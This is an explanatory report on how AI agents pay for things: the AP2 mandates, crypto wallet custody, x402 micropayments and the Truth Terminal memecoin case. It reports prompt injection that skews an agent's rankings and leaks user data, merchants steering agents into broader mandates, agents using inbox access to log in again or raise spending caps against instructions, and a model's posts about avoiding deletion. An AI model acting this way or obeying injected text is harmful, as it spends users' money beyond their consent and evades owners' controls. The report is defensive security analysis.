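A duplicate order raises a similar problem. To prevent an agent from buying twice, AP2 forbids it to present a second open mandate before it has received a rejection of the first. But the rule depends on the agent's own software to comply, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. Fixed code around the model would help, but a limit on the total enforced by the credential provider would help more because it would not depend on the agent.

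Other mistakes leave a valid record. The agent may have listed trail shoes when Ana runs on roads, and she may have approved the list without noticing. It may have chosen the $112 pair over an equally good $85 pair because of misleading text on the shop's page. The expiry date ensures that the agent orders by Friday, but Ana may have meant "by Friday" as the delivery date, and neither of the standard checkout conditions covers delivery. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, so they could add one for delivery, but shops' software would also have to be able to check it.

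AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest duration that lets the agent finish. In the documentation's example, a mandate for a $199 gold sneaker expires after one hour, but Ana's task needs three days. Waiting for a lower price is one of the main reasons to use an absent-person mandate, and it keeps the authority open for longer.

### When every record is valid

Suppose Ana changes her mind on Wednesday morning and tells the agent only to look. Her new instruction is in the assistant's conversation history, but the shop cannot see it. Luitel (2026) bases a criticism on a similar case in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, which Fortune republished from The Conversation. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the assistant's record shows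 the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

Luitel blames standing permission. The user may have connected the agent to a shop weeks earlier, and the access token from that day still permits a purchase. He proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records, and signed limits that the retailer checks before accepting the order. In the shirt example, the limits would include a ban on buying. He says AP2 provides some of this but doesn't set out who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

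The criticism applies fully to a card on file but only partly to AP2. If the user had signed no open mandate for a shirt, a shop that followed AP2 would refuse the order. The problem arises when an older mandate is still valid, as Ana's is. AP2 does not specify how to choose among existing mandates, so an agent could apply Tuesday's permission to Wednesday's task. Ana would need a way to cancel the mandate and have both the shop and the credential provider learn of the cancellation before Friday.

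Security researchers have found that the text around a mandate is often easier to corrupt than the mandate itself. Debi and colleagues tested an AP2-style agent under version 0.1 and found that malicious text in the content it read could change how it ranked products and make it leak user data, even though the mandates were properly signed (recounted in Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). Another early study found that attackers could reuse mandates or attach them to the wrong purchase.

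Aviv and colleagues then examined version 0.2. They catalogued 48 threats in five ways of deploying the protocol and rated eight of them high in at least one. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera at no more than $50, but the agent ended up with a mandate for up to $80, payable to any seller. The merchant had given a plausible reason for the broader terms, and a weakened check in the agent's software let them through. The user then approved them on the trusted surface, and every signature was valid.

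The ratings deserve less weight than the demonstrations. Aviv and colleagues average a standard severity score with a score for the risks that an AI agent adds, then multiply by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations and nobody has yet seen them in use. For the corruption of an agent's context before signing, this gives

(8.3 + 6.5)/2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2,

where 7.0 is the threshold for "high". The 6.5 is a sum of ten judgements, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Lowering just one of them by half a point would bring the result to 6.9 and the rating to medium. The scores also assume that a deployment has no protections in place.

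The way a company deploys AP2 can weaken accountability too. If Ana buys through a marketplace, her mandate may name only the marketplace and leave out the small seller that set the price and shipped the shoes. Aviv and colleagues also describe shared platforms on which the credential provider cannot tell which party is making a request, so the signed records identify only the platform as a whole.

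*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults in the written rules of AP2, ACP, x402 and a fourth protocol called MPP. The researchers translated the rules into a form that Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, can analyse. For a requirement such as "one authorisation leads to at most one payment", Tamarin either proves that no permitted sequence of messages breaks it or produces a sequence that does. The researchers reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and reported 40 new problems, including ten in AP2 and five in ACP.

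Two of the AP2 problems are directly relevant to Ana's order. The protocol's software library could mistake one merchant for another when neither had an identification number, because it then compared only names and websites. The library also let a program verify a payment mandate without checking that the mandate belonged to the final checkout. A careful developer could avoid this fault by including that check, which correctly rejected mismatches. In ACP, the record of a successful identity check did not have to specify the checkout it applied to, and one version of the interface did not require the reference that prevents a repeated request from creating a duplicate order.

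None of the 40 findings has been demonstrated in a product that people use, and real systems often contain checks that the specification omits. Jiang and colleagues tested their 13 new x402 findings on three separate programs and reproduced only five in all three. Extra checks or unsupported features prevented the other eight in at least one program. A written rule that permits an error is still worth fixing early, because any new developer may implement it as written.

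Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against the reuse of mandates, and Aviv and colleagues accept that it fixed some of the earlier problems. AP2 requires fixed code to verify every mandate, and it keeps language models off the trusted surface, the screen where the user gives consent. These rules do not ensure that the user's conditions are correct, so Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum and warn when a mandate does not restrict the payee. They also recommend that a fixed rule outside the model reject any amount above the user's original limit.

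Jiang and colleagues sent their findings to the developers of all four protocols, and several were still being investigated or fixed when the paper appeared. On Luitel's question of who pays, Google says that AP2 supplies evidence and that payment networks should use it to set their own liability rules. The specification also leaves it to others to store and retrieve that evidence, so even with a well-designed mandate, Ana might have to depend on the shop or her assistant's company to produce a copy.

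## Crypto wallets and who holds the key

Ana's credential provider can refuse to issue a payment token for an order above her maximum. No company has that role when money leaves an ordinary blockchain address, because the network accepts any transfer with a valid signature if the address holds enough money to cover it. Whoever can produce that signature therefore has custody, or practical control, of the money.

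A written contract does not change who can spend. Suppose the consultancy hires a contractor to set up its agent's wallet, and their agreement lets the contractor keep a copy of the private key for emergencies only. If the contractor signs a transfer of the whole balance when there is no emergency, the network processes it like any other payment. The consultancy can sue and may well win, but the court cannot make the network reverse the transfer, so it would have to order the contractor to repay.

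*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, calls the private key a bearer asset and contrasts it with the access keys that companies issue for their web services. A company can cancel an access key or limit what it allows, but a private key works for anyone who has it, and the owner of an ordinary address cannot cancel it. The owner can only move the money to a new address before someone else takes it.

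A person can have custody without ever seeing the key. Many wallet services keep the key where nobody can read it and produce a signature for anyone who logs in correctly, so a person with the right password or access to the right email inbox can spend the money. Custody can also be lost. Circle, the company that issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, warns developers who use one of its wallet types to store the secret that authorises signing separately from a recovery file. A developer who loses both still owns the money but cannot spend it.

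### Five arrangements

The table orders five arrangements by how easily the principal can stop the agent and take back unspent money. None of them lets the principal recover money the agent has already paid out.

| Arrangement | Who can spend | Who can change the cap | Who can empty the wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company holds the key | The company, and the agent within the cap | The company | The company |
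| Two machines or parties hold shares of the key, and the agent sees neither | The agent, within the cap and while its login lasts | The user, through the wallet service | The user, if both shares take part in signing |
| A smart-contract account gives the agent a limited, expiring key | The owner, and the agent within its limits until the expiry date | The owner, by signing new terms and cancelling the old ones | The owner |
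| The agent's software holds the whole key | The agent and anyone with a copy of the key | Nobody, because the balance is the only limit | The agent and anyone with a copy of the key |
| A secure enclave holds a key that no person can read, and only the agent's program can use it | The program | Only someone the program's code allows | The program |

In the simplest version of the company-held wallet, the consultancy keeps the key on its own server. The agent requests a payment, and the server signs it if it fits the cap and the list of payees. To stop the agent, the consultancy deletes the agent's login. The consultancy can then sign a transfer of the balance to itself. Companies can also hire a provider to run the signing machines. Circle hosts these machines by default for its developer-controlled wallets, but they sign only for someone who has a secret that the customer keeps on its own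 server. If the agent runs on that server and can read the secret, it can do anything with the wallet that the company can.

A split key works differently. A private key k is a whole number below some very large number n. In one simple form of splitting, one party holds a random number a and the other holds b, where

k = a + b (mod n).

With n = 97 and a key k = 58, the shares might be 23 and 35. The holder of 23 learns nothing about the key, because for each of the 97 possible keys there is a second share that would produce it. In a real wallet, n has 78 digits. The two parties exchange messages to compute a signature together, and neither ever assembles k. Circle's *UC-secure Distributed Key Generation for Hardware-Bound Shares* describes the common commercial form, in which the provider must co-sign every transaction and so can block any of them. The principal usually cannot withdraw the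 balance alone.

A smart-contract account enforces spending limits on the blockchain. The contract's code determines which signatures it accepts, so the owner can keep an unrestricted main key and give the agent a second key that allows only small payments and expires on Friday. The agent can then pay without any company's approval. But if the owner cancels the permission early, the agent can keep spending until the cancellation is recorded in a block. An owner who signs a new $50 permission without canceling the old $200 one has given the agent permission to spend $250.

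In the fourth arrangement, which includes the consultancy's $10 wallet for ship records, the agent holds the key. Stablecoin Insider, a trade site, warns that if someone pastes a private key into an agent's instructions, the model becomes the signer, with no daily cap, no list of approved payees and no second person to approve payments. A principal who kept a copy of the key can still move the balance to another address, unless the agent or a thief has moved it first. Without a copy, the principal has to ask the agent to send the money back.

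A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that can hold a key even the machine's operator cannot read. Coinbase describes the one behind its server wallets as having no permanent storage, no connection to the outside network and no administrator login. Private keys exist in readable form only inside it. The enclave protects the key from theft, but a separate rule determines who may use it. With Coinbase's server wallets, the developer has a Wallet Secret that authenticates each request, and can replace a lost one through Coinbase's website. A principal can take back control of such a wallet about as easily as any other wallet whose key a company holds.

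The fifth arrangement arises only if the agent's own program runs inside the enclave, creates the key there and accepts no outside secret. The principal may then be able to switch off the machine, which stops the payments but may also destroy the only means of reaching the money. Some projects choose this design to free an agent from its maker's control.

### Coinbase's Agentic Wallets

Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. In the announcement, *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) promise spending caps per session and per transaction, and say that the private keys stay in enclaves in Coinbase's infrastructure, where the model cannot reach them. They also call the wallets non-custodial and speak of "true self-custody". The documentation for the command-line version, *Agentic Wallet CLI*, calls the product a self-custody wallet that the agent controls,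 although the same page says the keys are kept with Coinbase.

These descriptions are consistent if "non-custodial" means that Coinbase cannot read the key. Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*, which describes the underlying wallets, says that it cannot. The payments vendor Eco writes that Coinbase also splits the keys into shares, but Coinbase's page rules that out. Coinbase still runs the software that applies the caps and blocks transfers to sanctioned addresses, so the agent cannot pay anyone without Coinbase's service. In the table's terms, this is close to a company-held key, except that Coinbase says it cannot sign by itself.

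The agent's authority also depends on the version. In the version that gives a chat assistant payment tools, Coinbase lets the agent pay only for x402 services, and only the user can change the limits, add funds or send money to an arbitrary address. In the command-line version, the agent can also send USDC to any address and swap it for other tokens, within the caps. A thief who manipulates the command-line agent can have it send the money directly. With the restricted agent, the thief would first have to set up a paid service, which is more work but possible.

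Coinbase ties a command-line wallet to an email address and opens it with a six-digit code sent there. If each login starts a new session, an agent that can read the inbox could get around a $20 session cap by logging in five times and spending $100. A daily or monthly cap would limit the total across sessions.

Coinbase also lets users of its related consumer wallets export their private keys. Anyone with an exported key can sign transfers without going through Coinbase, so limits that only Coinbase's software enforces would not apply to those transfers. An agent given such a key would fully control a wallet that was previously recallable.

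Other companies use a similar design. One mode of MetaMask's command-line wallet for agents keeps the key in a server-side enclave and separates the agent from the user's main wallet.

### Circle's Agent Wallets

Circle (2026) launched Agent Wallets in May as part of a set of tools for agents. Each wallet's key is split into shares that the agent never sees. Circle says that the user keeps custody and that the company cannot move funds without the user's involvement. But Circle hosts both machines that hold the shares, and they sign once the user has logged in. A thief who breaks into one machine doesn't get the key. Keeping both shares with Circle gives less protection against Circle itself than keeping one on the user's phone would, because the user has to trust Circle to keep the machines separate and require the login.

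The default cap is 100 USDC a month. Users can set their own caps per payment, day, week and month, and limit the wallet to approved addresses. An example in Circle's documentation sets caps of 100 USDC per payment, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. If an agent with these caps malfunctioned and spent as fast as it could, it would spend 500 USDC on each of the first four days, and the weekly cap would then block it until the eighth day. It would reach the monthly cap on the sixteenth day, after 50 payments. The weekly cap delays the loss without reducing the month's total, so an owner who checks the account after a week can stop the agent before it spends the remaining 3,000 USDC.

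The caps cover USDC and Circle's euro stablecoin, but the wallet can also hold other tokens. A transfer limit doesn't restrict which contracts the agent can call either, so Circle recommends adding a list of approved contracts on every blockchain the agent uses. The caps don't exist on test networks, so a developer can't test them without using real money.

Circle acknowledges that an agent with access to the user's email inbox can log itself in and perform every wallet operation. A login lasts seven days. Raising a cap requires a second code, which Circle sends to the same address. Circle's instructions for agents, listed on skills.sh as *agent-wallet-policy*, reserve this step for a human at the user's own terminal, but an agent that can read the code and type the command could ignore them. The many people who want an assistant to handle their email should use a different address for its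 wallet.

Circle applies spending policies only to agent wallets. Its command-line software also supports local wallets, and those have no such caps.

### An x402 payment, step by step

The protocol x402 takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", one of the standard codes with which a web server answers a request. In full, each of the consultancy's look-ups goes through six steps:

1. The agent requests a ship's record over the web, as a browser would request a page.
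2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the payment method, blockchain, token, amount, payee's address, item for sale and time limit. USDC counts in millionths of a dollar, so a tenth of a cent appears as 1,000 units.
3. The wallet signs an authorisation. It contains the payer, the payee, the amount, the start and end of the period in which it is valid, and a nonce, which is a number for one-time use.
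4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached. The server passes this to a facilitator, which checks the signature and compares the payee and amount with the server's terms.
5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain. The USDC contract checks the signature, the time and the nonce, moves 1,000 units to the seller and marks the nonce as used, so nobody can redeem the same authorisation twice.
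6. The facilitator confirms the payment, and the server returns the record with code 200, which means success.

Nothing in the USDC contract makes the seller complete the last step. It moves the money whether or not the record ever arrives.

In *Signed but Unbound*, Shengwei You, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sampled 26,653 USDC payments of this signed type on Base between 4 May and 16 November 2026. They could read the details of 86.9% of them, and registered x402 facilitators had submitted 97.8% of those. The median payment was about half a cent, and 99% were below a dollar. A small number of larger payments probably accounts for much of the 32-cent average that Ling and colleagues found over a partly overlapping period.

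The network fee for settling such a payment was about $0.00072 in mid-November, or 13% of the median payment and 72% of the price of one of the consultancy's look-ups. The facilitator pays this fee, so someone has to subsidise very small purchases, charge for the service or settle many payments together.

Companies' own totals are larger and harder to interpret. Reppel and Nickerson report more than 50 million x402 transactions by February 2026, and Eco repeats an April figure of 165 million transactions worth $50 million. These totals presumably include the circular payments that Ling and colleagues found.

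Control of the protocol is concentrated, even though it is open. Crypto News Navigator reports that Coinbase and Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, formed the x402 Foundation in September 2025 to promote adoption, and that Coinbase released version 2.0 that December. Circle has since launched its own facilitator. The 2026 sample included 14 registered facilitators, but Coinbase's submitted 92.5% of their payments. Regardless of the foundation's formal role, an outage or policy change at Coinbase's facilitator would therefore affect most x402 payments on Base.

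### What a person approved and what the signature permits

A mandate such as AP2's names a merchant, a sum of money and an expiry date, while a wallet signs a message containing an address and a number of token units. The code of the contract that receives the message determines what the signature allows, so two messages can show the same payee, amount and date and still permit very different things.

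*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, describes a hypothetical case in which a person lets an agent buy a coffee subscription for at most 25 USDC by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit, a message that lets someone else draw on the balance. The permit contains the seller's address, 25 USDC and Friday's date, so everything on the wallet's screen matches the order.

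But Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit to the token contract. Once someone has submitted it, the right to draw 25 USDC does not expire, and whoever controls the seller's address can send the money anywhere. A thief who steals the seller's key next month can take the buyer's 25 USDC. Simulating the permit would not reveal the problem, because the permit moves no money. In one of the researchers' tests, an attacker used a permit like this to take 285.09 USDC, 30 days after the buyer's mandate had ended.

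To state the requirement exactly, let a mandate consist of a blockchain, a token, a set of payees Y, a total K and a period from t₀ to t₁. Someone who obtains the signed message causes a series of transfers, in which transfer i pays vᵢ to recipient rᵢ at time τᵢ. The mandate allows the series only if it uses the right token on the right blockchain and

every rᵢ is in Y, Σvᵢ ≤ K, and every τᵢ lies between t₀ and t₁.

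A signature respects the mandate if every series of transfers that anyone could cause with it meets the mandate's conditions. This test assumes that the agent, seller and facilitator may all be dishonest. The signature and the contract that executes it must therefore together fix the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution. If they leave any of these open, an attacker can choose a value outside the mandate.

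Suppose the coffee buyer's mandate allows $25 in total and lasts for seven days:

| What the signature leaves open | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Recipient | A thief receives $25 on the second day |
| Total, because it allows $25 a day | The seller collects $175 over the week |
| Time of execution | The seller collects the $25 a year later |
| None of the three | The seller collects at most $25 within the week |

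Permits always fail this test because they don't fix the recipient or the time of spending. The authorisation in step 3 of the x402 payment can pass because it specifies the amount, recipient and time, but the agent can still overpay by signing twice. If the coffee seller's server is slow to respond, the agent may assume that the payment failed and sign a second $25 authorisation. Each authorisation is within the mandate, but the seller could redeem both and collect $50.

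The limited key of a smart-contract account needs the same three bounds. An owner who approves "$25 a day" may have only one day's purchase in mind. Restricting the payee is also harder than it looks. If the agent's key can authorize others to withdraw money as well as make transfers, the agent can let the approved payee withdraw from the account, and the payee can then send the money to anyone.

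You et al. built a program called Closure that works out everything a message permits before the wallet signs it. They generated 2,130 messages, ran 62,979 attack sequences against them on private copies of the contracts, and found 1,680 messages that let money move outside the mandate. Simulating the intended payment missed half of these. Checking the displayed fields and expiry date, combined with a list of approved addresses, let 265 through. Closure rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. Its median decision time was at most 12 millionths of a second for each type of message.

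The facilitator's check in step 4, which applied to 780 of the unsafe messages, was also weak. It let 120 through when the terms came from the buyer's mandate and 690 when the seller wrote them. In an ordinary x402 payment, the seller writes the terms and the facilitator never receives the mandate. If a seller asks for ten times the agreed price and gets a signature for that amount, the payment will pass the check.

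The researchers chose the faults themselves, so these numbers show which checks fail on which faults, but not how often real wallets sign unsafe messages. They also wrote both Closure and most of the attacks. As a partial safeguard, they ran a separate testing program that generated its own attack sequences. It broke 49 of the 56 unsafe messages in its sample and none of those Closure had accepted.

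They then added Closure to Coinbase's published x402 client software for two trial checkouts on a private network. In one, a $25 payment to the approved shop went through. Closure blocked a new request for $26, although the client's limit was $40 and the buyer still had $75. A working wallet would also need a reliable way to convert dollars into token units and a reliable directory to match the shop's name to its payment addresses. If the directory listed a thief's address under the shop's name, Closure would approve the payment.

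### Which order the payment was for

Fixing the recipient, total and time does not tie a payment to one order or to one facilitator. *Signed but Unbound* uses a narrower kind of mandate that requires one payment of the exact amount, for a named order, through a named facilitator. A right to draw ten tokens would not meet this requirement, because the seller could take five tokens twice and stay within the limit.

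The usual x402 authorisation fails too, because anyone who obtains a copy can submit it. At least 98.7% of the payments in the Base sample used this kind. Someone with a copy cannot redirect the money or change the amount, but can submit the authorisation before the facilitator does. The facilitator's attempt then fails, and the seller may think the buyer has not paid. The person with the copy can also wait until just before the authorisation expires. The median payment in the sample settled with 296 seconds left before expiry, and 0.6% had more than 30 days left.

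Someone can also present one payment as if it were for a different order at the same price. The consultancy's 2,000 look-ups are a good target because they all have the same payer, payee and price. A seller that records which nonce belongs to which request can tell them apart, but one that checks only the payee and amount cannot. When You and colleagues compared payments within 20-second slices, 40.1% had the same payer, payee and amount as another payment and an overlapping period of validity. They measured how often confusion was possible and did not observe anyone exploiting it.

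x402 clients could tie each payment to its order by computing the nonce as a hash of the order's terms, instead of picking it at random as they normally do. The seller could then repeat the calculation to check that the payment belongs to that order. In tests on copies of the deployed contracts, this change alone stopped all 300 attempts to pass off one order's payment as another's.

Tying the payment to one facilitator is more complicated. If the seller has an ordinary address, the money must first go to an intermediate contract that checks who submitted the payment and then forwards it. The buyer's wallet therefore shows the contract's address as the payee. When the researchers tried this in MetaMask, neither the merchant nor the order appeared on the approval screen. This restricts the payment more tightly, but the buyer can no longer see who will receive the money unless the wallet maker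 adds a screen that translates the contract's terms. A Coinbase payment system already ties payments to both the order and the facilitator, but it accounted for only 0.5% of the sample.

A wallet provider's spending cap also cannot stop every payment. When an agent grants the right to draw money from its wallet, Circle counts the full amount against the cap at that time, but it cannot block later withdrawals made outside its systems. If an agent grants a trading contract the right to 80 USDC in November and the owner lowers the monthly cap to 10 USDC in December, the contract can still draw the 80 USDC.

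A check on the signature is more effective because it can stop the agent from granting the right at all. This works only if the check runs between the agent and the key, which is possible when a company holds the key or a service signs with a split key. An agent that holds the whole key could sign without running the check.

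## The Truth Terminal case

Truth Terminal, an account on the social network X whose posts are written by a language model, became known as a millionaire without holding the key to its wallet. In 2024 an investor gave it bitcoin, and traders then sent tokens to a wallet in its name. By January 2025 those tokens were worth tens of millions of dollars on paper. The model's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet throughout.

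### The model and the grant

Ayrey is an artist and web designer in New Zealand who experiments with language models. In early 2024 he set two copies of Anthropic's model Claude talking to each other automatically and published the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms. According to Pirate Wires, the site collected about 9,000 conversations. In one, the models made up a religion based on "goatse", an obscene image that became notorious on early internet forums.

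Ayrey next tried to build a model that would talk like him. He further trained Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and modify, on his own chats with Claude. A mistake in his code gave far too much weight to messages that had made Claude refuse. The resulting model's output was crude, attention-seeking and often about the goatse religion. It also included text about not wanting to be deleted and about getting onto other computers.

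The X account probably opened in June 2024, the month given in Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024), though Pirate Wires dates it to July. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, soon followed the account and began bargaining with it in public. The model's posts rejected a sale, so he proposed a grant. The posts then requested its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Andreessen called the terms acceptable, asked for a bitcoin address and sent $50,000. Protos dates the transfer to 9 July.

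Accounts differ on where the address came from. Arkham (2024), a blockchain-analysis company, says the model created a wallet and replied with its address. According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an undated article that was online by June 2026, the model invented an address, and Ayrey then created a real wallet and corrected the post before Andreessen paid.

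No other account confirms that the model invented an address, but MDZ's version is the more plausible one. A model cannot reliably do the arithmetic needed to compute a bitcoin address from a private key just by writing text, so someone must have used ordinary software to create the wallet. Language models also often make up strings that look right. MDZ's further claim, that a transfer to the false address would have lost the money for ever, is less likely. Bitcoin addresses contain a checksum, a few characters computed from the rest, and wallet software rejects nearly every made-up address because the checksum is wrong. The money would have been in danger mainly if the model had reproduced a real address from its training data.

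MDZ also reports that Ayrey gave the model access to this bitcoin wallet, and that the model's first expense was $1,000 paid to Ayrey for access to an image generator. If so, the model had some authority to spend the grant, although the only payment described went to the person who had set up the wallet.

### GOAT and the donated tokens

On 10 October 2024, an anonymous person created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a token named after a phrase in the model's posts. GOAT is a memecoin, a token with no business behind it whose price depends on how much attention it gets. Its creator used Pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token on the Solana blockchain. Protos reports that neither Ayrey nor the model created GOAT, contrary to a popular story that the AI launched it with Andreessen's money.

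The model did promote GOAT. The Information writes that Ayrey did not prompt it to, while Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that traders who had already bought GOAT coaxed the model into discussing the token. Both accounts can be true, because the model read and answered other users' posts. The model soon wrote that it endorsed GOAT, and the token's market capitalisation (the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens) rose from $4,000 at launch to $19 million. Pirate Wires puts the later peak at $1.3 billion.

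On 12 October the account published a Solana address for receiving GOAT. Some holders sent tokens as thanks. Others had created memecoins and sent a share, hoping that a post from the account would raise the price. Pirate Wires counts thousands of memecoins made in the model's honour, and one of them, Fartcoin (FARTCOIN), reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

Anyone can send tokens to a public address without the recipient having to accept them, and someone who has just created a billion tokens can give away 20 million at almost no cost. Much of the fortune therefore consisted of tokens that their makers had given away, in effect, to advertise them.

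### How large the fortune was

Press estimates of the fortune range from $500,000 (Daily Dot) to $66 million (MDZ). Figures from Unchained (in late October), Index.vn, and Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, fall in between.

| Date | Reported value | What it included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2024 | Just under $500,000 | The wallet, when GOAT cost about 25 cents | Daily Dot |
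| 24 October 2024 | About $9.4 million | $1.4 million in GOAT at 70 cents, and $8 million in other tokens | Unchained |
| Printed as April 2024, probably January 2025 | About $40 million | About $1.5 million in GOAT and dozens of other memecoins | Index.vn |
| 23 January 2025 | $43 million | More than 500 kinds of token | Vasileva |
| "At the peak" of GOAT's price | $66 million | No breakdown | MDZ |

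Most of the rise between the two October figures came from other tokens. By 24 October the wallet held $8 million in tokens such as FARTCOIN, far more than its GOAT was worth. The GOAT holding also gained value, perhaps only because the price rose. IQ.wiki counted 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet, worth $832,000 at the time. That much GOAT would have been worth about $480,000 at 25 cents and $1.35 million at 70 cents, so the holding could have almost tripled in value in about a week without anyone sending more.

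Index.vn's date of April 2024 cannot be right, because GOAT did not exist yet. January 2025 fits much better. Vasileva reports that the wallet then held about 0.5% of all GOAT, or roughly five million tokens, and CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) gives a price of $0.3158. At that price the tokens were worth $1.58 million, close to Index.vn's $1.5 million. The $1.5 million is therefore part of the $40 million, and the two figures do not conflict.

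MDZ's $66 million is harder to date. At GOAT's peak, 1.93 million GOAT would have been worth only about $2.5 million, so nearly all of the total must have been in other tokens. Ayrey sold 15 million FARTCOIN from the wallet on 21 January 2025. Valuing those at Vasileva's price of $1.45 each and adding them to her $43 million gives about $65 million. The $66 million may therefore be the wallet's value shortly before that sale, some time after GOAT had peaked, though MDZ's wording suggests otherwise.

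None of these totals is an amount that anyone could have spent. Each multiplies the number of tokens by the latest price, which may come from a very small trade. Many memecoins trade against a pool, a smart contract that holds both the token and money and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $100,000, so that the price is 1 cent, and a wallet holds 20 million tokens worth $200,000 on paper. If the owner sells them all, the pool ends up with 30 million tokens and

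(10 million × $100,000) / 30 million ≈ $33,333.

The owner receives about $66,667, a third of the paper value, and the price falls by 89%.

Vasileva writes that most of the donated tokens could not be sold without essentially killing the projects behind them. One donated token, BORI, made up more than $25 million of the $43 million. FARTCOIN had far more buyers, but Ayrey still used a private sale to avoid a crash. *FARTCOIN Crashes After $25M Sell-Off, Trust in Terminal of Truths Shaken* (Jacob, 2025) puts that sale at $25 million, or about $1.67 a token. It is unclear whether this was the price the buyer paid or the tokens' market value that day. A cautious estimate of the usable fortune in January 2025 would include the proceeds of this sale, the remaining 5.1 million FARTCOIN at some discount, and little else.

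Vasileva's figure of $43 million is the latest dated valuation, but memecoin prices change so fast that it is almost useless for estimating what the tokens are worth now.

### Who wrote the posts

Ayrey said in July 2024 that the posts were the model's own but that he filtered them "to check for isms and infohazards". Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* also reports that the AI wrote the posts and Ayrey approved them. Some descriptions omit his role. Squiffs, for example, calls the account "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence".

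A language model can continue the same text in many ways. Ayrey told Agnew in an interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he chooses the continuations that lead somewhere new. So the model may have written every word, as Ayrey claimed in October 2024, while he still had a large influence on what the public read.

Selection can make a rare behaviour look typical. If a model endorses a token in one draft out of ten, someone who reads ten independent drafts has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of finding at least one endorsement to publish. However, Ayrey may not have needed to search for endorsements. When users complained about the model promoting tokens, he replied that all its branches were then "coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how it handled mentions. At that point, his choice of branch probably affected the wording of the posts more than whether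 they promoted tokens.

The traders also influenced the model, because their messages became part of the text it was continuing. Pirate Wires reports that the account once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the model's exposure to messages about cryptocurrency.

### Who held the keys and sold the tokens

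According to MDZ, Ayrey created the Solana wallet and gave the model no access to it. This is consistent with his October 2024 statement, quoted in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, that he managed the wallet, would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, and would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent process for governing them.

On 23 October the account posted that it had no personal autonomy because it had no wallet. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, asked whether its creator fully controlled the existing wallet and offered to help set up another that the model could control. The account did not respond to the offer and instead asked what species someone called Russell was. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog, and Unchained reports that the price of a memecoin called RUSSELL jumped. The question affected the token's price even though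 the model could not sign transfers itself.

People also made the decision to sell. Ayrey and a finance committee discussed the wallet in early January 2025 and accepted an offer from an anonymous buyer, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). The buyer agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. An ordinary token transfer cannot enforce such a promise, and outsiders could not hold an unnamed buyer to it. FARTCOIN fell by more than 16% in the 24 hours around Ayrey's announcement.

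Some of the proceeds went into GOAT. CoinGape reports that an unidentified holder swapped 902,374 FARTCOIN for 3.07 million GOAT, and Vasileva writes that many people connected the swap to Truth Terminal. The trading data support this rumour, because adding 3.07 million to the 1.93 million GOAT counted in October gives five million, or 0.5% of the supply, which is the share Vasileva reports.

The model may have influenced spending decisions. Index.vn reports that Ayrey discussed spending proposals with it and compared the arrangement to a child star's trust fund. But the model's agreement would be weak protection, because Ayrey trained it and chooses among its outputs, and Pirate Wires reports that it has repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money.

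### Permission, keys, ownership and return

| | Who may spend | Who holds the key | Who owns the asset | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's bitcoin | Ayrey, and the model if MDZ is right about its access | Ayrey, and perhaps software that the model can use | Probably Ayrey | Ayrey can end any access the model has; Andreessen can only ask |
| Donated tokens until January 2025 | Ayrey | Ayrey | Probably Ayrey | The senders can only ask |
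| Donated tokens under the foundation | The people who run the foundation | People acting for the foundation | The foundation, if the transfer is complete | The senders can still only ask |

Andreessen kept no control over the money he gave. MDZ describes the grant as unconditional, and Squiffs calls it a one-time payment. A recipient's list of purposes is not normally a condition set by the giver, though it could be argued that he gave the money for the purposes the model had listed, since he called those terms acceptable. He could have kept a way to stop by promising $5,000 a month for ten months and ending the payments if he disliked the results. Instead he sent the whole $50,000 in bitcoin, and no bank or issuer can reverse a bitcoin payment.

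The people who sent tokens were in a similar position but had different motives. Many wanted the account to post about their token in return, but neither Ayrey nor the model had promised this. Senders whose tokens the account never mentioned had no obvious claim to get them back. Returning tokens voluntarily would also have been awkward for Ayrey, because a creator who received a large batch could have sold it and crashed the token's price.

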